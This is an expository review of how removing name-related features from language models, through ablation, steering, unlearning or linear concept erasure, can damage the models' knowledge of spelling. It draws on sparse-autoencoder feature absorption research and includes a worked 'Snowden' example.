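# Damage to spelling knowledge when features tied to sensitive names are removed from language models

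## How language models hold names and their spelling

A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of a text, and during training it learns many facts about people, places and events. Developers and researchers sometimes want to remove some of these facts because a name has become a political or legal problem. Making a model forget Barack Obama, for example, raises the question of whether it can still give O as the first letter of "Obama" and spell unrelated words such as "October" and "umbrella".

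In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) identified a single neuron in Qwen2.5-7B, a mid-sized open model, that affects recall of facts about Obama. Suppressing it removed most of that recall and left the model's recall of facts about Donald Trump almost unchanged. They did not test surface-form knowledge, which is what a model holds about how a word is written or sounds (its first letter, full spelling, length or rhyme). No published study seems to have removed a politician from a model and then tested this knowledge, so the effect on spelling has to be judged from related evidence, some of it measured and some inferred.

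### Tokens and the missing letters

Most language models receive text as numbers rather than letters. A program called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are often whole words and sometimes parts of words, and replaces each with a number. The usual method, byte-pair encoding, starts from single characters and repeatedly merges frequent neighbours, so common words end up whole and rare ones stay in fragments. Itzhak and Levy (2021) point out in *Models In a Spelling Bee* that the number has no internal structure, so nothing about the token for "cats" marks it as beginning with c. The model uses the number to look up one row of a large table. This row is the token's embedding, a list of values that training adjusts.

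How a tokenizer splits a word depends on details that human readers ignore. *What do tokens know about their characters* (Kaushal and Mahowald, 2022) gives the example of a GPT tokenizer that keeps "dictionary" whole when a space comes before it, splits it into "d" and "ictionary" when none does, and splits the misspelling "dicionary" into "d", "icion" and "ary". Kaushal and Mahowald estimated that a long word, with its inflected forms and misspellings, appears in more than 200 different tokenizations in a large corpus. A model that knew the letters in each token could connect all of these, and they proposed this as one reason why models learn spelling. When they tested the idea, simple word vectors held a little more letter information if the tokenization of the training text varied slightly, but the gain disappeared if it varied a lot.

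Training text contains little direct information about spelling. People almost never write down which letters a word contains, since any reader can see them. In *The Strawberry Problem*, Cosma, Rușeți and colleagues (2025) describe this as low mutual information, meaning that the words around a token carry almost no signal about the characters inside it. They trained small models on 19 artificial text-editing tasks and found that the models learned to handle characters suddenly and late in training, and even later when the vocabulary was larger. They compare this to learning commonsense facts that nobody bothers to state.

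To find out where this knowledge comes from, Sato and Sasano (2026), in *How Do Language Models Acquire Character-Level Information?*, trained small models on deliberately corrupted text and tested whether the token embeddings revealed which letters a token contains. Guessing would score 50%, and a model trained on ordinary web text scored 66.7%. When they replaced every letter at random, leaving no words, the score was still 58.2%. The 8.2 points above chance can only come from the tokenizer, whose merging rules make some letter sequences more likely than others at the edges of tokens. In another test, they replaced each token's spelling with a fixed random string. This preserved grammar and sentence meaning but removed the link between a word's spelling and its meaning, and the score fell to 53.8%.

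The second result matters for removal because, if part of a model's spelling knowledge depends on meaning, an edit that targets meaning might also affect spelling. English words that look alike often have similar meanings ("slip", "slide", "slope") or the same grammatical role (adverbs in "-ly"), and a model seems to use these regularities to infer letters. The effect on removal is an inference, since Sato and Sasano did not remove anything from a finished model, and their models were small and trained only on English. The spelling of proper names may also depend less on meaning than that of ordinary words, because names have few meaningful endings.

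### What probes find

Most of the evidence on spelling inside models comes from probes. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict one property, such as a word's first letter, from a model's internal values. If the probe succeeds on words it wasn't trained on, those values contain the information in a recoverable form, though the model may not use it.

The early studies looked only at the embedding table. Itzhak and Levy trained a small network to spell a token from its embedding alone. For the English models RoBERTa-Large and GPT2-Medium, it spelled about a third of unseen tokens exactly right, and it spelled none right when given random vectors. Some of that success came from related tokens in the training data ("dog" helps with "dogs"). Without them, the figure dropped to 17 or 18%.

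Kaushal and Mahowald asked an easier question, whether a token contains a given letter, and reported an average score of 93.7 out of 100 for the model GPT-J, compared with about 48 for random vectors. That average is probably too high. According to Sato and Sasano, it matches the result for the letter z alone, and Kaushal and Mahowald's own breakdown supports this, with vowels scoring between 83 and 86. Sato and Sasano also kept the probe from using the fact that longer tokens contain more letters, and measured an accuracy of 84% for GPT-J, so the finding holds but the effect is smaller than first reported.

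Hiraoka and Inui (2025), in *Spelling-out is not Straightforward*, later studied where four models of about seven or eight billion parameters hold the letters of a token. The best speller, LLaMA3-8B, spelled 94% of single tokens correctly. But in the three models with large vocabularies, a probe on the embeddings could reliably recover only the first letter, with over 80% accuracy, and did worse at each later position. The remaining letters became recoverable in later layers, with a sharp jump a little before the halfway point in LLaMA3-8B. So the first letter is partly fixed in the token's embedding, and the model reconstructs much of the rest as it runs.

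In the widest survey so far, *Character Information in Language Models*, Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026) studied 16 open models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They placed each word in a sentence that contained no question about it (*The word "cat" appears in this sentence*) and probed the word's own tokens. In all 16 models, the probes read the first and last letters better than a guess from the word's length or its unordered set of letters would. For the first letter, 53 to 56% of that signal was already in the embedding, and the middle layers added the rest. The probes could not read word length at the word itself, only at the point where the model was about to answer a question about length. An edit made at a name's own tokens would therefore seem to threaten the first letter more directly than the length, though nobody has tried it.

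How plainly the embedding encodes spelling is still unsettled. Hiraoka and Inui found that a linear probe, the simplest kind, could not extract letters from embeddings, so they used a small neural network instead, whereas Acharya and colleagues used linear probes throughout. Acharya and colleagues also acknowledge that their training and test words could share tokens, so the probe may sometimes have recognised a familiar token rather than a letter. According to both studies, first-letter information is partly in the embedding and partly in what later layers add, so an edit to one of them need not destroy all of it.

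A wrong answer doesn't prove that a model has lost its knowledge of a word's letters. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) found that early layers can encode a letter count that late layers then suppress. Models trained to reason at length avoid some of these failures by writing words out letter by letter. In *SubTokenTest*, Hou, Hu and Zhang (2026) had models reconstruct a text from a log of keystrokes. DeepSeek-V3 never succeeded, while its reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-R1, succeeded 94% of the time but generated far more text. This method works only if the model first converts tokens to letters correctly. If a removal damaged that step, the reasoning would presumably continue with the wrong letters.

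### Directions, features and latents

An edit that could affect a name and a letter together acts on the residual stream, a long list of numbers that the model carries for each token. The list begins as the token's embedding, and every layer reads it and adds to it. One can treat the list as an arrow in a space with thousands of dimensions. Much current research assumes that a feature, meaning a property of the text that the model represents, corresponds to a direction in that space. For example, "starts with S" would be one direction and "is about Barack Obama" another.

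The assumption that models represent features as directions has a good deal of support but may not hold in every case, and a probe can mislead even where it does. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) describes a model with one direction for "red" and another for "triangle". A probe trained to find red triangles will succeed by adding the two directions, even though the model has no separate feature for red triangles.

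The usual measure of how far two directions overlap is their cosine similarity,

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|},$$

which is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposed. Models appear to represent many more features than they have dimensions, an arrangement called superposition, and they can do so only if the directions overlap slightly.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a tool for pulling the overlapping features apart. It is a second, smaller network that researchers train on a model's activations, the values that flow through it, while the model itself stays frozen. In the notation of Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, it takes an activation $a$ and computes

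$$f=\sigma(W_{enc}\,a+b_{enc}),\qquad \hat a=W_{dec}\,f+b_{dec}.$$

The first half, the encoder, produces a list $f$ with many thousands of entries, called latents, and training pushes nearly all of them to zero on any given token. The decoder then rebuilds the activation as a sum of directions, one for each latent that fired. Each latent therefore has an encoder that determines when it fires and a decoder direction that it adds to the sum.

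The words that activate a latent may not match the information it writes. A latent may fire on only one word and still write a direction that includes that word's first letter. This happens in feature absorption, where a specific latent takes over part of a general latent's role. A researcher who labels latents only by the words that activate them will miss this first-letter information.

### Ways of taking a name out

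Ablation sets the activation of a latent or neuron to zero. If latent $i$ has activation $f_i$ and writes the direction $d_i$, ablating it changes the residual stream from $a$ to $a-f_i d_i$. An SAE never reconstructs an activation perfectly, so careful experimenters, including Chanin and colleagues, add the reconstruction error back to ensure that only the ablated latent changes.

Negative ablation multiplies the activation by a negative number $\alpha$ instead, which gives $a-(1-\alpha)f_i d_i$. With $\alpha=-3$, which Yona and colleagues used on the Obama neuron, the edit subtracts four times the neuron's original contribution. This reverses the contribution rather than only removing it, and does the same to anything else that the direction contains.

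Clamping fixes a latent's activation at a chosen value, either on every token or only where the latent would have fired anyway. A low value suppresses a concept, and a high value introduces it. Yona and colleagues did something close to introducing a concept when they replaced a person's name in a question with "X" and set that person's neuron to a chosen value at the X. The model often answered correctly.

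Steering adds a vector to the residual stream while the model runs. *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) describes a common way to compute this vector, which is to average the activations over each of two contrasting groups of examples and take the difference. The vector then contains whatever separates the groups. If one group always mentions a politician and the other never does, the vector could include the letters of the politician's name as well as facts about the person.

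Unlearning normally changes a model's weights, usually through further training. The developer supplies a forget set, which contains the data whose knowledge should be removed, and a retain set, which contains the data whose knowledge should stay. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the ideal result as a model that behaves as if it had been trained from scratch on the retain set alone. When the target is a person, developers usually build the forget set from texts about that person. The name's tokens therefore recur throughout the forget set, and training has no built-in way to separate knowledge about the person from knowledge of the name as a string.

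### Why anyone would remove a name

A sensitive name is the name of a person, place, body or event that someone wants suppressed for political or legal reasons. Xi Jinping's name is a clear political example. Chinese law requires developers to restrict politically sensitive content, and *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) describes restrictions imposed through both training and filters on the online service. Restricted models typically deflect. In one sample exchange in *Refusal Steering* (2025), a model asked about Xi's most controversial decisions responds by praising poverty alleviation. A model that deflects may well retain all the information it had. But a filter on a company's servers has no effect when people download the model and run it themselves, which gives a developer under legal pressure a reason to remove the information from the model itself.

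When a name must be removed for legal reasons, it usually belongs to a private person. The "right to be forgotten" in European data protection law lets people ask a company to erase data about them, and *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) cites support for this right as a central motive for unlearning research. Retraining a large model from scratch for each request would be far too expensive. A cruder remedy than unlearning is to block the name in the model's output, as ChatGPT did with a handful of personal names.

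### Where damage can fall

If the removal works, the model could become worse at spelling the removed name, other strings that share its tokens, or unrelated words.

Loss of spelling knowledge is hardest to judge when it affects the targeted name itself. A model that cannot give the first letter of the 44th US president's surname is working as intended, because the answer depends on a fact that the developer set out to remove. Giving the first letter of "Obama" requires only the token that the user has just typed, but whether failure at this counts as damage depends on the removal request. A government that wants a name to vanish may welcome a model that cannot write it. A private person who asked for the deletion of personal data did not ask for that, and a clerk who uses the model to alphabetize a client list needs the letters whether or not the model holds any facts about the clients.

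Harm to other strings that share tokens with the removed name is unambiguously collateral damage, a loss that the removal was not meant to cause. Removing "George Bush" might disturb "Kate Bush" or the London district "Shepherd's Bush" if the tokenizer uses the same "Bush" token in all three. Longer names break into pieces that appear in many other strings. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "Eiffel Tower", which becomes "E", "iff", "el" and "Tower", so removing it might also affect other strings that contain "Tower".

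The likelihood of damage to spelling knowledge may depend on which part of the model is edited. Feucht and colleagues found that information about a name's separate tokens fades from its last token position within the early layers, as if the model were combining the tokens into one item. Editing the combined item might leave the separate tokens intact, while changing their embeddings would affect how the model processes every text that contains them.

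Unrelated words share no tokens with the name, but they can share letters with it. "October" and "Obama" both start with O, so if the removal weakened a general "starts with O" feature, the model would get worse at spelling "October" but not "umbrella". If it also got worse at spelling "umbrella", that would suggest broader harm to its spelling. Either loss would be collateral damage, because a request to forget Barack Obama doesn't cover the spelling of unrelated words.

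## Theory: when removing one direction also removes another

The name "Snowden" begins with S, so wherever a feature for the name is active, a feature for the letter should be active too. The letter feature should also be active on other words, such as "sugar" and "September". Chanin and colleagues call this a hierarchy, with the letter as the parent feature and the name as the child. They showed that when features form a hierarchy, training favours a sparse autoencoder that mixes them.

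### Why training favours mixing

An SAE's training loss usually has two parts: the error in rebuilding the activation, and a sparsity penalty that grows with the total activation of the latents. If the SAE has one latent for "Snowden" and another for "starts with S", both fire on "Snowden" and both add to the penalty. If the name latent also adds the letter direction, the letter latent can stay at zero on that token, and the SAE rebuilds the same activation with a lower penalty.

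Chanin and colleagues tested this in a toy model with four features, represented by perpendicular directions in a 50-dimensional space. Feature 0 was active in 25% of the training examples and each of the others in 5%. They trained an SAE with four latents on sums of the active directions. When the features were independent, the SAE recovered all four perfectly. They then made feature 1 occur only with feature 0, as a name occurs only with its first letter, while keeping feature 1's overall rate at 5%. The latent for feature 0 stopped firing whenever feature 1 was present, and the latent for feature 1 output the sum of both directions. Features 2 and 3, which remained independent, were still recovered perfectly.

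Their proof makes the saving exact. Let $\ell$ be the letter's direction and $n$ the name's, both of length 1 and perpendicular, and let $\delta$ be the degree of mixing, from 0 (none) to 1 (full). The letter latent has encoder $\ell-\delta n$ and writes $\ell$, while the name latent has encoder $n$ and writes $n+\delta\ell$. On the name's token the activation is $\ell+n$, so the letter latent fires at $1-\delta$ and the name latent at 1. Together they write

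$$(1-\delta)\,\ell+(n+\delta\,\ell)=\ell+n,$$

which is correct for every $\delta$. On other words with the same first letter, only the letter latent fires, at 1. If the name occurs with probability $p_{\text{name}}$ and those other words with probability $p_{\text{other}}$, the average penalty is

$$p_{\text{name}}(2-\delta)+p_{\text{other}}.$$

More mixing always lowers it. With the toy model's frequencies, 5% and 20%, it falls from 0.30 without mixing to 0.25 with full mixing.

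The proof assumes that the name latent's direction can grow longer when the letter's direction is added to it. Many SAEs instead fix these directions at length 1, which makes the benefit of mixing smaller. In those SAEs, mixing reduces the sparsity penalty on the name's token from 2 to about 1.41, rather than to 1. The proof also compares only SAEs of this one form and does not show that training will find the mixed one.

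Chanin and colleagues found partial mixing in versions of the toy model where feature 1 sometimes occurred without feature 0. When this happened in 5% of cases, the latent for feature 0 still fired when both features were present, but at 0.67 instead of 1. For names, the theory predicts that the amount of mixing depends on which tokens a latent responds to. A latent that fires only on the token "Snowden" always fires on a word starting with S. If it also fires on "Edward", "whistleblower" or "he" in texts about Snowden, its link to S is much weaker, so it should contain less of the feature for S.

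Two later theoretical papers reach similar conclusions by different arguments. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) proves that hierarchies create mixed solutions in which training can settle, which would explain why careful training does not remove them. According to *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026), an SAE separates two features stably when switching one off does not change the range of values the other can take. A name and its first letter do not meet this condition, because switching off the letter rules out the name.

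Actual training may not reach the solution the theory favours. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, packed 256 features into 64 dimensions, made some of them hierarchical and trained 200 SAEs. None recovered all the features, and none contained a latent that cleanly merged two of them. Most latents were blurred, typically with a cosine similarity of 0.5 to 0.7 to the closest true feature. Another 3,300 runs with a more common optimiser also produced no recoveries or merges. So the proof explains why a name latent might contain a letter, but the amount has to be measured for each latent. A blurred latent could also carry other spelling information that the two-feature theory does not predict.

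The word "absorption" has a second meaning in this literature. *HiPACE* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses it for the case where an SAE replaces several related concepts with one shared direction, such as replacing "apple" and "pear" with "fruit". The paper calculates that this gives a lower training loss when the sparsity penalty exceeds $\alpha^2k/(k-1)$, where $k$ is the number of related concepts active at once and $\alpha$ is the size of what distinguishes each from the others. With a single name on a single token, $k$ is 1 and no penalty is large enough. The result therefore gives no reason to expect a name latent to merge into a letter latent.

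The SAE mixes the name and the letter, but the language model may well represent them separately. The mixing becomes a problem when someone uses the SAE's latents to edit the model.

### A worked example

Suppose that "Snowden" is a single token and that its latent writes a direction $d$ of length 1, whose cosine with the "starts with S" direction $\ell$ is only 0.12. The latent fires at 5. The general letter latent has a cosine of 0.6 with $\ell$ and fires at 1 on ordinary S-words such as "sugar", but stays silent on "Snowden". (The proportions come from a latent for the word "short" that Chanin and colleagues found in a real SAE.) The letter signal, meaning the part of the activation that lies along $\ell$, is then the same for both words:

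$$5\times0.12=0.6\qquad\text{and}\qquad 1\times0.6=0.6.$$

The name latent fires so strongly on its own token that it supplies the whole letter signal of 0.6 there, despite a cosine of only 0.12. Setting the latent to zero removes all of that signal. Experimenters often need negative ablation to change a model's behaviour. With a factor of −3, this lowers the letter signal to $0.6-4\times0.6=-1.8$. The activation would then point away from S, which could make the model less likely to answer S than if it had no information at all.

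For the other S-words, the outcome depends on the kind of edit. Zeroing the name latent's activation, or multiplying it by a negative number (negative ablation), changes nothing on "sugar", because the activation is already zero there.

An editor can also remove the direction itself, whether or not the latent fires. *MidSteer* (Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues, 2026) defines this projection for a direction $d$ of length 1 as $a-(a\cdot d)\,d$, which subtracts however much of $d$ the activation $a$ contains. If "sugar" overlaps with $d$ only through its letter signal, it contains $0.6\times0.12=0.072$ of $d$. Removing that lowers its letter signal by $0.072\times0.12\approx0.009$, which is $0.12^2$, or about 1.4%, of the original 0.6.

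Steering by a constant vector subtracts the same amount at every position. Subtracting $5d$, which is enough to cancel the name latent on its own token, also lowers the S signal by 0.6 at every position. The signal on "sugar" drops from 0.6 to 0, and the signal on "table" drops from 0 to −0.6.

| Edit | "Snowden" | "sugar" | "table" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Set the name latent to zero | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
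| Multiply the name latent by −3 | −1.8 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Project $d$ out everywhere | 0 | 0.59 | 0 |
| Subtract $5d$ everywhere | 0 | 0 | −0.6 |

The method of removing a name matters as much as the overlap between the name and letter directions. The overlap is 0.12 in every row, but "sugar" loses nothing, almost nothing or everything, depending on the method.

Subtracting the constant preserves the information about the first letter. "Sugar" and "table" are still 0.6 apart, so a probe trained after the edit could tell which one starts with S. But the model's later layers were trained on the old values, and they would now receive the signal from "sugar" that they used to receive from "table".

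The 1.4% for projection is also a best case, because it is based on the assumption that "sugar" is unrelated to Snowden. "Surveillance" starts with S and probably shares some meaning with the name. If its activation contained 2 units of $d$, projection would remove $2\times0.12=0.24$ of its letter signal, which is 40% of an initial signal of 0.6. Projection should therefore do the most damage to words that resemble the name in both spelling and subject.

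Some evidence suggests that projection can do much more harm than the arithmetic for "sugar" implies. In *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025), projecting out a concept's direction at a single layer also removed the other concepts and badly damaged the model's ability to predict text. Steering only the components whose activation fell within the target concept's usual range changed the target about as well as ordinary steering and did far less damage to text prediction. Although the experiment did not involve names or letters, this result fits the table, where edits that depend on the name latent firing leave "sugar" unchanged.

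### Taking the letter out first

The overlap can be removed before the edit. Instead of $d$, the editor uses

$$d'=d-(d\cdot\ell)\,\ell,$$

which is the name latent's direction without its letter component. Since $d'$ is perpendicular to $\ell$, subtracting any multiple of it leaves the letter signal unchanged. Every entry in the first two columns of the table would then be 0.6, and every entry in the last would be 0. The change to the direction is tiny, as $d'$ is only 0.7% shorter than $d$. Chanin and colleagues used this projection to check their "short" latent, and ablating what was left no longer had a significant effect on the model's first-letter answers.

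A similar repair has worked for a whole word. *From Geometry to Behavior* (2026) describes a steering vector for analogies that overlapped with the output direction of the token "Imagine". At high strength, the vector made the model keep repeating "imagine". Projecting out the directions of the problem tokens shortened the vector by 1 to 5% and reduced this failure by 75 to 92%, and the steering still worked. At normal strength, the original and repaired vectors performed about equally well, so a small overlap may go unnoticed until someone applies the edit at high strength.

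Some unlearning methods use the same idea. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) makes the direction to be forgotten perpendicular to the average activation on retained text. On models with 1 and 3 billion parameters, simply subtracting the average for retained text from the average for text to be forgotten gave a direction that began to harm fluency at lower strengths than the perpendicular one. For image generators, *Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (2026) proves that this kind of projection leaves everything within the protected set of directions unchanged. Its main method reduces the weight of protected directions instead of deleting them, because a hard cutoff is brittle.

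The repair protects only the features the editor lists. Protecting the first letter takes up to 26 directions, which is few in a space with thousands of dimensions, but the last letter, the letters in between and the rhyme would need their own. Making two directions perpendicular also doesn't guarantee that their effects are independent. In *Behavioral Couplings* (2026), steering towards one behaviour also produced another, and could still do so after the second behaviour's direction had been projected out at every layer. Spelling may have the same problem. Hiraoka and Inui found that models reconstruct much of a word's spelling in later layers. If those layers use the word's identity to do this, removing a name could affect its spelling even when the name and spelling directions are perpendicular.

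### Erasing a name completely

So far the edits have removed one chosen direction, which leaves open whether other traces of the name remain. Linear concept erasure sets a stricter goal, which is that no linear classifier should be able to detect the concept at all. *LEACE* (2023) proves that this holds exactly when the average activation is the same with the concept and without it. It also gives the edit that achieves this with the smallest average change to the activations:

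$$r(x)=x-W^{+}PW\,(x-\mathbb{E}[x]).$$

The formula subtracts the average activation from $x$ and rescales the result with $W$, so that activations vary equally in every direction. $P$ then picks out the part correlated with the concept, $W^{+}$ undoes the rescaling, and the formula subtracts the result from the original $x$. Gaintseva and colleagues show that ordinary projection along the difference between the two averages is the special case in which the data need no centring or rescaling.

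Fully erasing a name conflicts with keeping its spelling. After full erasure, the average activation on "Snowden" must equal the average on all other tokens in every direction, including the letter direction $\ell$. If one token in ten starts with S and has a letter signal of 0.6, and the rest have none, the overall average is 0.06, so the signal for "Snowden" would have to fall from 0.6 to about 0.06. This conflict arises whether or not an SAE mixed the two features, because the first letter helps distinguish the name from other tokens.

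A method that protects a chosen property cannot avoid this loss. In *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025) introduce SPLICE, which adds a condition to LEACE that keeps the overall correlation between the activations and a second label. They tested it by removing gender stereotypes about professions from Llama models while trying to keep factual gender, such as that of "waitress". In Llama 3 8B, one unit of factual information originally multiplied the odds of "he" over "she" by 19.0. The multiplier fell to 7.7 after LEACE and to 13.4 after SPLICE. In Llama 2 7B, SPLICE raised it from 15.7 to 24.3, so the model's behaviour changed even though the correlation was kept. Applied to a name, SPLICE could preserve information about letters across the vocabulary as a whole. But it would also make the average activation for the name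 equal to the average for other tokens, so the model would still lose the information that "Snowden" starts with S.

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that when two labels are associated, no edit can meet three demands at once: erase the first label across all the data, keep a linear signal for the second, and leave no linear trace of the first among examples that share the second. The paper proposes giving up the first demand and erasing the first label only within groups that share the second. For "Snowden", that would mean comparing the name with other words that start with S instead of with all words. Both groups have the same first letter, so the difference between their averages should contain almost no S signal, and removing it would leave the first-letter information in place.

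He and colleagues tested their method on images and assumed that all four combinations of the two labels occur. That assumption fails for a name, because "Snowden" always starts with S. An editor can still compare "Snowden" with other S-words, but nobody seems to have tried this on a language model. The comparison gets harder as the editor protects more of the spelling. Keeping the second letter as well would limit it to words that start with "Sn", and keeping all seven letters would leave no other words to compare. A model that holds a name's full spelling in linear form also holds enough to identify the name, so an editor cannot completely erase the name linearly and still keep its full spelling in that form.

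Most removal requests, however, do not require complete erasure. To make a model forget facts about Edward Snowden, a developer has to break the link between the name and those facts, but the model can still recognise the string. The conflict is unavoidable only if the name itself has to become undetectable.

### Where the assumptions may fail

The calculations assume that models represent names and letters as linear directions. LEACE does not protect against nonlinear classifiers, which might still recover an erased name or its first letter. How far models encode spelling linearly is unsettled. If part of the spelling is encoded nonlinearly, some of it might survive an edit that removes the whole linear signal, but protecting a single letter direction would also protect less of the spelling.

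They also assume that the editor knows the directions. In practice the editor estimates them from a sample of text, and LEACE's guarantee holds exactly only for the data used to fit it. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates that 86 to 94% of a random change perpendicular to a steering vector has no visible effect on the model's output, and that the rest barely affects the behaviour being steered. Very different vectors can therefore suppress a name equally well, and how well a vector suppresses the name doesn't show how much letter signal it contains.

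Finally, the worked example edits one layer, while a model has dozens. Erasing a concept at one layer does not stop later layers from computing it again, so *LEACE* includes a procedure that erases it at each layer in turn. *LEACE* reports that removing part-of-speech information (noun, verb and so on) from LLaMA 7B this way raised the model's prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while removing random directions left it at 0.69. Part of speech matters for almost every word, so removing a single name should raise the error far less, but *LEACE* did not test concepts that narrow.

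Whether an edit can affect spelling also depends on the layer. Chanin and colleagues found that in Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers, first-letter information moves from the word's token to the answer position at around layer 18. Editing the word's token after that point has little effect on the answer, even if the edit removes the letter signal completely.

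## Dissecting features: spelling found inside word and name features

The figures in the "Snowden" example came from a real latent for the word "short" in Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. The experiments that produced them are still the clearest evidence that a word's feature can also encode its first letter, and that the model relies on this spelling information.

### The first-letter task

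Chanin and colleagues gave the model a few completed lines such as "tartan has the first letter: T", followed by an unfinished line about a new word such as "dog", for which the correct next token is D. They used only words that form a single token and contain only English letters. Gemma-2-2B is good at naming the first letter of tokens of any length, but it gets worse at spelling out whole tokens as they get longer.

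For each letter, they trained a linear probe on the residual stream at the word's own token, with 80% of the words for training and 20% for testing. The probe's weights give a direction for the letter, and any latent can then be compared with that direction. To find out whether the model uses a latent, they set it to zero at the word's token and measured the change in

$$m=g_y-\frac{1}{25}\sum_{l\neq y} g_l .$$

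Here $g_l$ is the model's raw score, or logit, for answering with letter $l$, and $y$ is the correct letter. $m$ is the correct letter's logit minus the average logit of the wrong letters, and it should fall if the latent was supplying the letter.

The SAEs came from Gemma Scope, a public collection by Google DeepMind, and had about 16,000 or 65,000 latents each. For most letters, one or two latents pointed much closer to the probe's direction than the rest. But none of the SAEs classified first letters as well as the probes did. When few latents fired on each token, the letter latents were rarely wrong but missed many words. They missed fewer words when many latents fired, but also responded to words with other first letters.

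### The letter inside "short"

In one SAE for layer 3, latent 6510 looks like a feature for words starting with S. Its F1 score, which combines how often its firings are correct with how many S-words it covers, is 0.81 out of 1. Yet it does not fire on "short", even though the model can spell that word and the probe detects the S. Instead, latent 1085 fires, which responds to "short", "SHORT" and similar forms.

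Setting latent 1085 to zero lowered $m$ by more than 6, while the effect of every other latent was well below 0.5. Logits are on a logarithmic scale, so a fall of 6 cuts the odds of S against a typical wrong letter by a factor of about 400. Since $m$ comes from the model's final output, the fall already includes anything later layers did to restore the letter. The preference for S became much weaker, but the model could still answer correctly if that preference was strong enough to begin with.

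Chanin and colleagues also tried to change the letter the model gives. They zeroed the general latent for the true first letter and set the latent for a randomly chosen letter to its usual strength. In layers 7 to 9, the best SAEs shifted the model substantially towards the new letter, but the effect varied widely between words, from a complete change to none. Absorption could explain some of the failures, because zeroing the general letter latent has no effect on a word where that latent is already inactive.

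### How often another latent carries the letter

A single example could be a fluke, so Chanin and colleagues defined an absorption rate and calculated it for hundreds of SAEs. The first step is to find the main latents for each letter, since a letter may have more than one. In one layer 0 SAE, for example, one latent fires on tokens that start with a lowercase l and another on tokens that start with a capital L. The method trains a probe on the single most useful latent, then on the best two, and so on. It counts an added latent as a main one if it raises the F1 score by more than 0.03.

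The method next collects up to 200 words per letter that the ordinary probe classifies correctly but on which no main latent activates. For these words, it estimates how much each latent contributes to $m$. It counts a word as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the letter's probe and an effect on $m$ at least 1.0 larger than any other latent's. The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number of words that the probe classifies correctly.

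Chanin and colleagues chose these thresholds by inspecting examples, but report that a fairly wide range would work about as well. For instance, the required lead of 1.0 could be anything from 0.5 to 3. Most absorbing latents had a cosine similarity of 0.05 to 0.15 with the probe, so the value of 0.12 for "short" is typical.

Absorption occurred in every SAE they tested. The rate was higher in SAEs with more latents and in SAEs with fewer latents firing on each token. It showed no clear pattern across layers, and the letters affected varied widely from one SAE to another, so an overall rate is little help in predicting absorption for a particular name. They also found absorption in SAEs they trained themselves on two other small models, Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. Some of the Llama SAEs were of the TopK type, which lets only a fixed number of latents fire and has no penalty on their total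 activation. Absorption still helps such an SAE, because representing a word with one latent instead of two allows another latent to fire.

The rate probably understates how common absorption is. It misses cases where two or more latents together represent the letter, or where the main latent still fires, but weakly. It also cannot detect absorption after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because by then the model has moved the first letter to the answer position.

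Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a set of tests for comparing SAEs, introduced a score that avoids these limits. It measures how much of the letter signal comes from latents other than the main ones:

$$\text{score}=\frac{\sum_{i\in\text{other}}a_i\,(d_i\cdot p)}{\sum_{i\in\text{other}}a_i\,(d_i\cdot p)+\sum_{i\in\text{main}}a_i\,(d_i\cdot p)} .$$

In this formula, $a_i$ is a latent's activation, and the unit vectors $d_i$ and $p$ are the direction the latent writes and the probe's direction. A word's score is 0 if the main latents supply the whole letter signal and 1 if they supply none of it. In the toy model with partial mixing, the general latent fired at 0.67 instead of 1. A word like that would score about a third, whereas the original absorption rate would not count it.

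The broader score no longer measures whether the model uses the letter information. With the benchmark's settings, every active latent that overlaps at all with the letter direction counts towards absorption. Some of this overlap must arise by chance, because an SAE has far more latents than the residual stream has dimensions. A low score therefore does not necessarily mean that any latent has absorbed the letter information.

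Someone who plans to remove a name could use the same arithmetic to calculate the share of a token's letter signal that ablation would remove. That share is the name latent's activation multiplied by its overlap with the letter direction, divided by the token's total letter signal. The calculation requires only a first-letter probe and no training of the model, but nobody seems to have published it for a politician's name.

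### An Einstein latent taken apart

The best published example of spelling inside a name's latent concerns a physicist and comes from *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025). They took an SAE with 49,152 latents for layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, an early and very small language model. They then trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the directions that those latents write instead of on the language model's activations. The meta-SAE had 2,304 entries, called meta-latents, and used about four on average to rebuild each direction. It therefore describes a latent as a sum of components that other latents share.

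The latent for Albert Einstein split into six components: science and scientists, famous people, space and astronomy, German, electricity, and words starting with a capital E. The paper's abstract and introduction omit the capital-E component, but its table of examples includes it. The table also lists a latent for rugby, with components for sports, references to Ireland, and words starting with R. The latent for the Android operating system has components for mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities, but none for a letter. These examples were chosen as illustrations, so they do not show how common letter components are among names.

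The descriptions are also approximate. The language model GPT-4o-mini wrote them after seeing which latents shared each component, and people then summarised them. When Leask and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini the descriptions of a latent's components and asked it to pick the matching latent out of five, it was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. So the descriptions are informative, but a component labelled "words starting with a capital E" may not match that category exactly.

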